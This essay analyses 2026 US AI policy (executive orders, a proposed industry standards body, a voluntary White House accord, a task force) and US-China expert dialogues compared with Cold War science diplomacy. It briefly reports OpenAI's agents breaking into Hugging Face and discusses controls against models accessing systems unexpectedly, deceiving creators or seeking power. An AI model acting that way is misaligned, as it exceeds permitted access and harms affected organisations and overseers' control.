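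Sean Cooksey, BGR's managing director and a former counsel to Vance, thought Sacks had "won the battle" by delaying the order but "lost the war" when Trump signed almost the same document. On this view, Sacks's call delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the review by up to 60 days, though the shorter review may not be entirely his doing because companies had been asking for one before he called. The earlier change from compulsory to voluntary sharing mattered more than anything that happened on 21 May.

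Jones Walker reads the cut from 90 days to 30 as a sign that the administration saw the review as a burden on competitiveness rather than a safeguard. Officials may have given up the time too easily, but a short review can still be serious. Demis Hassabis also chose 30 days when he proposed a much stronger system a month later.

Bessent and Wiles kept their roles in the final text. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, and the agencies that design the reviews must consult the White House chief of staff. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the Treasury's role partly as recognition of Bessent's work with the industry that spring. CSIS also questions whether the right offices are in charge, since much of the government's computer security expertise is elsewhere.

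### Voluntary in name

Sacks had warned that a voluntary system might become compulsory. The Commerce Department briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic after a dispute over the safety of Mythos and Fable, a related model for consumers. Bessent had first pressed the company to take the models down voluntarily. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the controls in early July. Bloomberg's sources said the episode left both Anthropic and OpenAI treating the president's June order as mandatory.

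This doesn't quite prove Sacks right, because the pressure came from older powers over exports, which the government would have had without any order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that cancelling the order wouldn't stop officials from getting access to models, and that they would get it through private arrangements without stable rules. The June order did not prevent this either. By October the Commerce Department had used its voluntary reviews on top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

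### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

The export controls gave developers a reason to want predictable rules. In mid-July Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a proposal for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The American securities industry funds FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms under government supervision. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes how the proposed body would work.

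1. AI developers would fund the body. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects.
2. Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for review, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception.
3. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whichever country it came from. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

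The standards body could also become stricter if the danger grew, and could even coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. In the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis called Mythos a "warning shot" and said he expected biological risks to follow. He wanted the body running by the end of the year.

Before publishing the plan, Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration and European officials, and discussed it with nearly every major AI lab. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised it, and Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall". Dario Amodei still preferred the federal agency he had called for in June, but Hassabis considered their ideas compatible.

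Bessent was helping to design a similar regulator. By late August, officials had circulated a draft executive order to create one, but the order had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cited two people who had seen a draft. Public accounts don't show how much of Bessent's version came from Hassabis.

The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources say that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk each spoke to Trump separately about the plan. They objected that it was unclear who would run the body and that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They preferred the administration's existing approach. Trump did not agree to create the body, which frustrated some of his staff.

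All three had commercial reasons to object. Meta and Musk's xAI compete with the companies they thought would dominate the body, and Nvidia sells chips to developers, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. But their worry was reasonable, because a testing body needs people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for a few developers or recently did. Google had a commercial interest too, because it was large enough to pay for the tests and could expect to help design them. Hassabis told Axios that being classed as a frontier lab would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have".

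Musk had praised the proposal in July only as a good starting point for discussion, so he could have meant what he said and still opposed the version that reached the president. He may also have wanted to avoid a public quarrel over a popular idea. Hassabis had collected public endorsements, but the conversations that seem to have decided the matter were private, and he would have struggled to answer objections he hadn't heard.

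The staff's method from June did not work in August. By then, Wiles, Bessent and other officials were meeting almost daily to discuss risks and possible rules, according to the Wall Street Journal. The 90-day review had been easy to compromise on because it could be shortened, but the objection to the standards body was about who would control it. The new plan would also eventually have required companies to pass a test, whereas the June order gave the government no new power over them.

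Trump's opinion of AI had hardly changed either. In June his aides had persuaded him that he could not put off a framework forever, which he could accept without believing that AI was very dangerous. On 10 September a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, and he answered, "No, I don't have any." On 14 September he said that a strong and smart president was the only AI regulation the country needed. A few hours later he called in to a live podcast recording where Sacks and Huang were on stage, and Huang put him on speaker.

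### What the companies' disagreements did

On 29 September, two weeks after the podcast, six companies signed the White House accord, officially called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Its four points centre on internal controls and independent audits. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had lunch with technology leaders at the White House the same day, as The News International reported in *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in and Amodei's essay on slowing AI development had made inaction harder to defend.

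Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, although their leaders had opposed the standards body weeks earlier. They probably signed because the accord lets each company hire its own auditor, which keeps competitors from controlling the testing. But an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, and nobody can use an unfavorable audit to stop a release.

Trump's decisions follow the companies' positions closely.

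| Proposal | Companies' positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review of up to 90 days (May) | OpenAI supportive, others wanted 14 days | Cancelled |
| Voluntary review of up to 30 days (June) | Anthropic and some other large developers supportive | Signed |
| Industry-funded standards body (July–August) | Google, OpenAI and Microsoft for, Meta, Nvidia and Musk against | Dropped |
| Voluntary accord (September) | All six signatories agreed | Signed |

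Administration officials told executives that it was hard to build a consensus when the industry was divided and chief executives called Trump directly. When the companies gave conflicting advice, Trump could leave things as they were and still be following expert advice. Opponents of new rules therefore had an advantage, because they only had to create doubt, while supporters had to get nearly everyone to agree.

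Trump's dislike of regulation could also explain the pattern. Each measure he signed required less of companies than the one he had just rejected, and he might have made the same four decisions even if every company had supported all four proposals. The export controls on Anthropic also show that his administration would sometimes act against a company's wishes without the industry's agreement.

Political donations do little to explain who won, because both sides had donors and could reach the White House. Meta and Nvidia had pledged money toward the White House ballroom. OpenAI supported both the May order and the idea of a standards body, and its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's side.

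Companies that asked for regulation also met with suspicion. Vance said that having so many of them beg for rules felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse". A company's advice is easier to believe when the listener thinks it goes against the company's own interest. But Sacks argued that rules would favour a few large developers, and anyone who accepted this could dismiss Amodei's or Altman's warnings as an attempt to hold back smaller competitors.

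Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also discussed creating a standards body of their own, and Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The three companies could set up shared tests without Trump's support, but they would need it to require Meta or xAI to take part. If Meta and xAI skipped the tests, they could release models sooner.

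### The task force and the December deadlines

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the accord. Its leaders answer to both Trump and Wiles, but her side does not control it, because Emil Michael and Sacks, both wary of new regulation, also take part. The force is also supposed to hear from consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Most of these groups had not had the direct access to Trump that some chief executives had.

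Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, told Curi on the record that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete. He and other officials think securities law can make outside audits nearly as strict as government oversight when the results go straight to company boards. Presumably their reasoning is that directors who ignore a bad audit, or mislead investors about it, could face legal action. This might make boards more careful about risks to shareholders, but it would do less about risks that fall mainly on other people.

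Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, partly because investors feared that the newly elected Democratic Congress would slow AI development. The next day the administration called off a meeting of Sacks's science council, whose members include Huang and Zuckerberg. The council had planned to advise the task force. CNA's *Trump administration delays meeting of high-profile tech panel* gave 13 November as the new date, but 华尔街见闻's *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026) reported that the Energy Department then withdrew that date.

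In *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, Rowe (2026) connected the cancellation to the election results. The White House gave no reason. The cancellation probably made little difference to Sacks and Huang, since neither had needed a council meeting to reach Trump before.

The task force met on 12 November and discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA reported that Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. OpenAI and other developers had sometimes disclosed break-ins by their AI agents weeks or months late. Incident reporting appeals even to a sceptic of regulation like Michael because it doesn't delay releases.

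On 3 December officials met the six signatories and, for the first time, attached dates to the accord.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

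The controls are supposed to monitor models around "critical areas" and make sure they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026). That would cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. But the companies and the administration had not yet fully defined the critical areas (IT之家, 2026, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*), and the accord has no penalties for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

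Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing what standards the company has to meet. The board committees are supposed to meet by the end of January, about two weeks before the task force's 120 days run out. The committees' reviews could then give the task force early evidence of whether voluntary promises are working, if the companies share what the auditors find.

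## Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts

The White House accord does not bind Chinese developers, and Chinese companies are not far behind the American ones. Since about 2018, experts from both countries have met to discuss AI in unofficial dialogues, also called track two. The experts don't represent their governments but may report to them. They often cite the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists met in much the same way. By December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had started an official dialogue on AI and promised a channel for warning each other about incidents, though it is hard to show that the experts caused either.

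### Pugwash and missile defence

Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War, including Leo Szilard, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. They spoke only for themselves. The meeting became the first of a regular series, similar to what Bohr had suggested to Roosevelt in 1944.

Missile defence was one of the main subjects in the 1960s. If the Soviet Union could shoot down half of all incoming missiles, the United States could restore its threat by building twice as many. It might build even more in case the defence worked better than expected, so a defensive system could speed up the arms race. American physicists made this argument at Pugwash, where many Soviet participants at first found it strange. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it when the US defence secretary explained it to him in 1967. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting each to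 two defensive sites.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista attributes this change partly to the scientists. Several Soviet participants held senior posts in the Academy of Sciences and could repeat the argument to officials at home. But the Soviet government also had reason to doubt its own defences around Moscow, and by then the Americans were building a system too.

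### Velikhov's access to Gorbachev

Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, knew many American scientists and could talk directly to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. After Ronald Reagan announced a plan in 1983 to shoot down missiles from space, Velikhov and his colleagues concluded, much as American critics of the plan did, that the Soviet Union could defeat such a system with relatively cheap countermeasures.

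At first Gorbachev only partly accepted this. In October 1986 he refused to cut nuclear weapons unless Reagan limited his programme to laboratory research. The physicist Andrei Sakharov argued against this condition at a forum in Moscow in February 1987. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped the condition for medium-range missiles, and the two countries signed a treaty on them in December. But his aide Alexander Yakovlev had already given him the same advice in private.

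Velikhov's influence is clearer on nuclear testing. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, but Reagan's government refused to join him, partly because it doubted it could detect cheating. In May 1986 the Academy signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and that summer American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet governments had resisted this kind of foreign monitoring for decades. But the Americans had to switch off their instruments when Soviet tests resumed in 1987.

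Based on interviews, memoirs and Soviet documents, Evangelista thinks the scientists had considerable influence. He argues that neither economic decline nor Reagan's military build-up can explain why Gorbachev chose these particular policies. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth give economic decline much more weight, since it gave Gorbachev a reason to end the arms race whoever advised him. The case for Velikhov's influence is strongest on monitoring, because the scientists negotiated and ran it themselves.

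Evangelista also concluded that a centralised state gives outsiders few ways to influence policy but lets a leader act quickly once persuaded. This should encourage anyone who hopes to influence Xi Jinping, but only if they can find someone like Velikhov.

### Kissinger's visit to Xi

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, could speak to Xi Jinping directly. On 20 July 2023 Xi received him in Beijing, in the villa where Kissinger had met Chinese leaders on his first visit more than 50 years earlier. Semafor's *Henry Kissinger meets Xi Jinping in Beijing* reports that Xi had not met John Kerry or Janet Yellen on their recent official visits.

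*Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), an account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, quotes Xi on friendship and Kissinger on the one-China principle but does not mention AI. *Kissinger Gets a Warm Welcome From Xi Jinping*, a Newser news digest, reports that, according to officials, Kissinger discussed AI and the war in Ukraine during the trip. This doesn't establish what he said about AI or whether he said it to Xi.

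The US State Department stressed that Henry Kissinger was travelling privately but said it "would not be surprised" if he briefed officials on his return (BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties*). James Zimmerman, a former head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Beijing, told Semafor that the visit was "nostalgia at best". Semafor also saw it as part of a Chinese effort to influence Washington through old friends and business leaders instead of diplomats. Kissinger may therefore have been more useful to Xi as a messenger than as an adviser.

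That October, Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison made their case publicly in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, on Kissinger's website. They argued that the United States and China were the only two AI superpowers and had little time to agree on limits, and they urged Joe Biden and Xi to hold a summit on AI. The two presidents met in Woodside, California, in November, two weeks before Kissinger died, and agreed to start official talks on AI.

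### The scientists' and former officials' meetings

Most participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are scientists, as they were at the early Pugwash meetings. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings and the statement from each.

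- Oxford, 2023: a call for global action on AI safety.
- Beijing, 2024: red lines for AI development.
- Venice, 2024: a description of AI safety as a "global public good".
- Shanghai, July 2025: a warning about AI systems that don't follow human intentions.

The Beijing statement would prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Under the enforcement scheme the article describes, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems won't cross these red lines, and countries could refuse market access to those that didn't comply.

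No agreement that the US and Chinese governments have announced includes these red lines. But the statements show that leading Chinese scientists will publicly endorse strict limits on AI, which makes it harder to argue that only Americans worry about losing control of it.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue focused on national security since 2019. Its American members include people who have worked on China or technology at the White House. One of them, R. David Edelman, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question. Unofficial experts can do that work, and governments can use or disown the results.

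A separate series of dialogues covers military AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an exercise in which a weapon from one invented country kills a pilot from another, and the country that owns the weapon blames the algorithm. The participants realised that nobody would believe this explanation without detailed safety standards agreed beforehand. An unnamed American participant, a former senior official, thought the exercise persuaded the Chinese side to go beyond general principles.

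The group also found that the two countries defined autonomous weapons differently. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said the two sides had been "talking past each other" until they wrote the definitions down. The Americans met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to brief them afterwards, so its conclusions had at least one clear way to reach the US government.

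### From Woodside to the nuclear statement

Several of these experts could claim some credit for the official talks that Biden and Xi agreed on in Woodside. The unnamed participant told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" on the leaders' list without unofficial dialogues, because officials first had to become comfortable with a complicated subject. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits Brookings and Tsinghua with helping to prepare the official meeting that followed. Kissinger had also publicly called for a summit weeks before Woodside. It is plausible that these experts had an influence, but both governments might have added AI to the agenda anyway, since ChatGPT had come out a year earlier.

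The official meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and went badly. The American delegation wanted to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese delegation wanted relief from export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

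China's foreign ministry sent mainly officials from its North America department to the meeting, while the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed a lack of diplomatic preparation. His criticism is awkward for the dialogue's supporters, because five years of unofficial talks had not helped the two governments agree on an agenda.

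Biden and Xi still reached an agreement that November, at a summit in Lima, where they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Sullivan 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the statement was "a breaking of the seal" and showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

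The experts had discussed AI and nuclear command for years, which may have made the idea familiar to Chinese officials. But the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. The sentence is therefore easier to trace to American government policy than to any unofficial meeting. If the experts contributed, they probably did so by making the commitment easier for China to accept.

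Sullivan also advised Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but he says they weren't particularly interested. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have changed this. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had alarmed both governments, and that they quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May 2026. About two weeks before the visit, three American policy researchers went to China to warn about loss of control over AI (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026, in *Ahead of Beijing*). Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. This suggests that Mythos influenced the American agenda more than the researchers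 did.

The governments agreed on more at each of three summits that year, but the results came slowly.

| Summit | What the two sides announced | What is publicly known to have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | An official dialogue on AI | A first session in September, during trade talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel, and another session by November | Bessent said in November that they were setting up the channel |
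| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By Bessent's account, humans must be involved in military decisions made by AI | No written text or method of checking |

China's commerce ministry disclosed the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The White House announced the channel for AI incidents the next day, 25 September, and named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

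Bessent described the plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the two countries would be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The National Committee itself runs an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy, which includes former officials from both countries and held its eighth meeting in Beijing in October 2025 (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*, 2025).

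As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the session due by November had happened or that the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi could discuss both at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

The incident channel is the expert proposal that most closely matches an official decision. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who takes part in the dialogue with Brookings, called for one in an article on 12 May 2026, but an American official had told reporters on 10 May that the White House wanted a communication channel for AI. Her article can't have been the source of the idea, though she may have suggested it privately years before. The Los Angeles Times traces the idea to Woodside in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave both governments a clear example of what such a channel would be for.

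### Who advises Xi on AI

Evangelista could read Soviet documents because the Soviet Union had collapsed. Outsiders have no similar documents for China's leadership, and they rarely see leaks like those that revealed who phoned Trump before he cancelled his order. They have to rely on official announcements, published articles and people's positions.

The Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior Communist Party leaders, sometimes names the experts who lecture to it. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, spoke at its session on AI in 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University spoke at another in April 2025. Their lectures show that they had access, but these are formal occasions and reveal little about whose judgment Xi trusts. Xi also wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his teaching and research, though the letter is better evidence that Xi respects Yao than that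 Yao advises him.

aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, names others who help shape the debate in China.

- Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026.
- Xiao favours narrow cooperation on clearly shared dangers. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao wants to extend the nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia, and to cooperate on a wide range of other subjects, including employment, climate change and public health.
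- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges about incidents and testing but says China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US".
- The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, warned in May that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Its essay cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs.

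The think tank's essay is a sign that international scientists' warnings reach people close to the Chinese government, but it doesn't show that Xi read the warnings or agreed with them. Xi said in Washington and again in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, but Chinese officials had used similar language for years.

China's vice premier He Lifeng worked with Bessent to create the dialogue, and its first session took place during trade talks. China's foreign ministry had led the Chinese side of the 2024 AI talks, so American experts who spent years getting to know Chinese diplomats may now need contacts among economic officials too.

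### Influence at home, spying and delay

Some people object that participants in unofficial dialogues can't change policy at home. Hass says he often heard this, both in government and after he left. Edelman concedes that unofficial experts will never have more access than officials, but hopes they will have better ideas. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop said retired officials can brief their old colleagues "over a beer", and hoped the Chinese participants did the same.

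That hope is hard to check, because an American participant can't easily tell whether a Chinese colleague is reporting to someone important or has come only to repeat the official position. Velikhov's American friends eventually saw results when Soviet officials let them install instruments, but the AI dialogues have so far produced no concession that would have been difficult for the Chinese government to make.

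Governments can also use the meetings to gather intelligence. The former official assumed that someone at every meeting had this job, but wasn't bothered by it, because the Americans wanted to pass on information and a Chinese intelligence report might get it to leaders faster. This reasoning works for safety methods, which become more useful when both sides know them, but not for details about a model's abilities or a country's defences, which participants would have to keep to themselves.

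Other critics worry more about delay. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claims. The Los Angeles Times describes an old pattern in which China says it is behind and wins concessions. Remler wants the United States to negotiate with that pattern in mind. Carnegie supports official dialogue but would reject any deal that offered China advanced chips in return for safety promises.

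Chinese officials have a similar suspicion. Sullivan says they tend to see American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap". As Crawford and Sobel's model predicts, each side discounts the other's advice. Unofficial experts can overcome this distrust only by offering evidence the other side can check.

The defenders' best reply to the objection about delay is that the agreements so far don't require anyone to slow down. The United States tightened its chip rules in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, so talking to China did not stop it from competing. That competition also limits what the talks could achieve. Trump told Fox News in May that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing. On 2 October, a week after the Washington summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he opposed closer cooperation.

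### Agreements that exist only in words

The Lima statement was one sentence long and provided for no inspections or penalties. The Shenzhen understanding was weaker still. Bessent described it on television, but neither government put it in writing, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. The two sides would still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human involvement is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

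Sullivan admits that the Lima statement may look like "low-hanging fruit", but he values it for showing that the two countries could do something about AI together. A modest start can lead further, as the Pugwash meetings did, though they took years to affect any treaty. The Lima statement is harder to verify than a nuclear test ban, however, because seismometers can detect a test and nobody has an equivalent instrument for showing that a human approved a missile launch.

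The incident channel could have more practical value, because a warning is useful even if the two sides don't fully trust each other. But it depends on each government learning of incidents itself. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force was still discussing national reporting standards in November.

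The experts in these unofficial dialogues could help with this, since they have already worked on how a country might investigate an accident involving an AI weapon and convince its rival that a fault caused it. They could compare what American and Chinese companies currently report, propose a threshold for notification and test it on invented incidents. If the governments then adopted that threshold, dated drafts from the experts' meetings would be much better evidence that the experts had influenced them than anyone has for the Lima statement.
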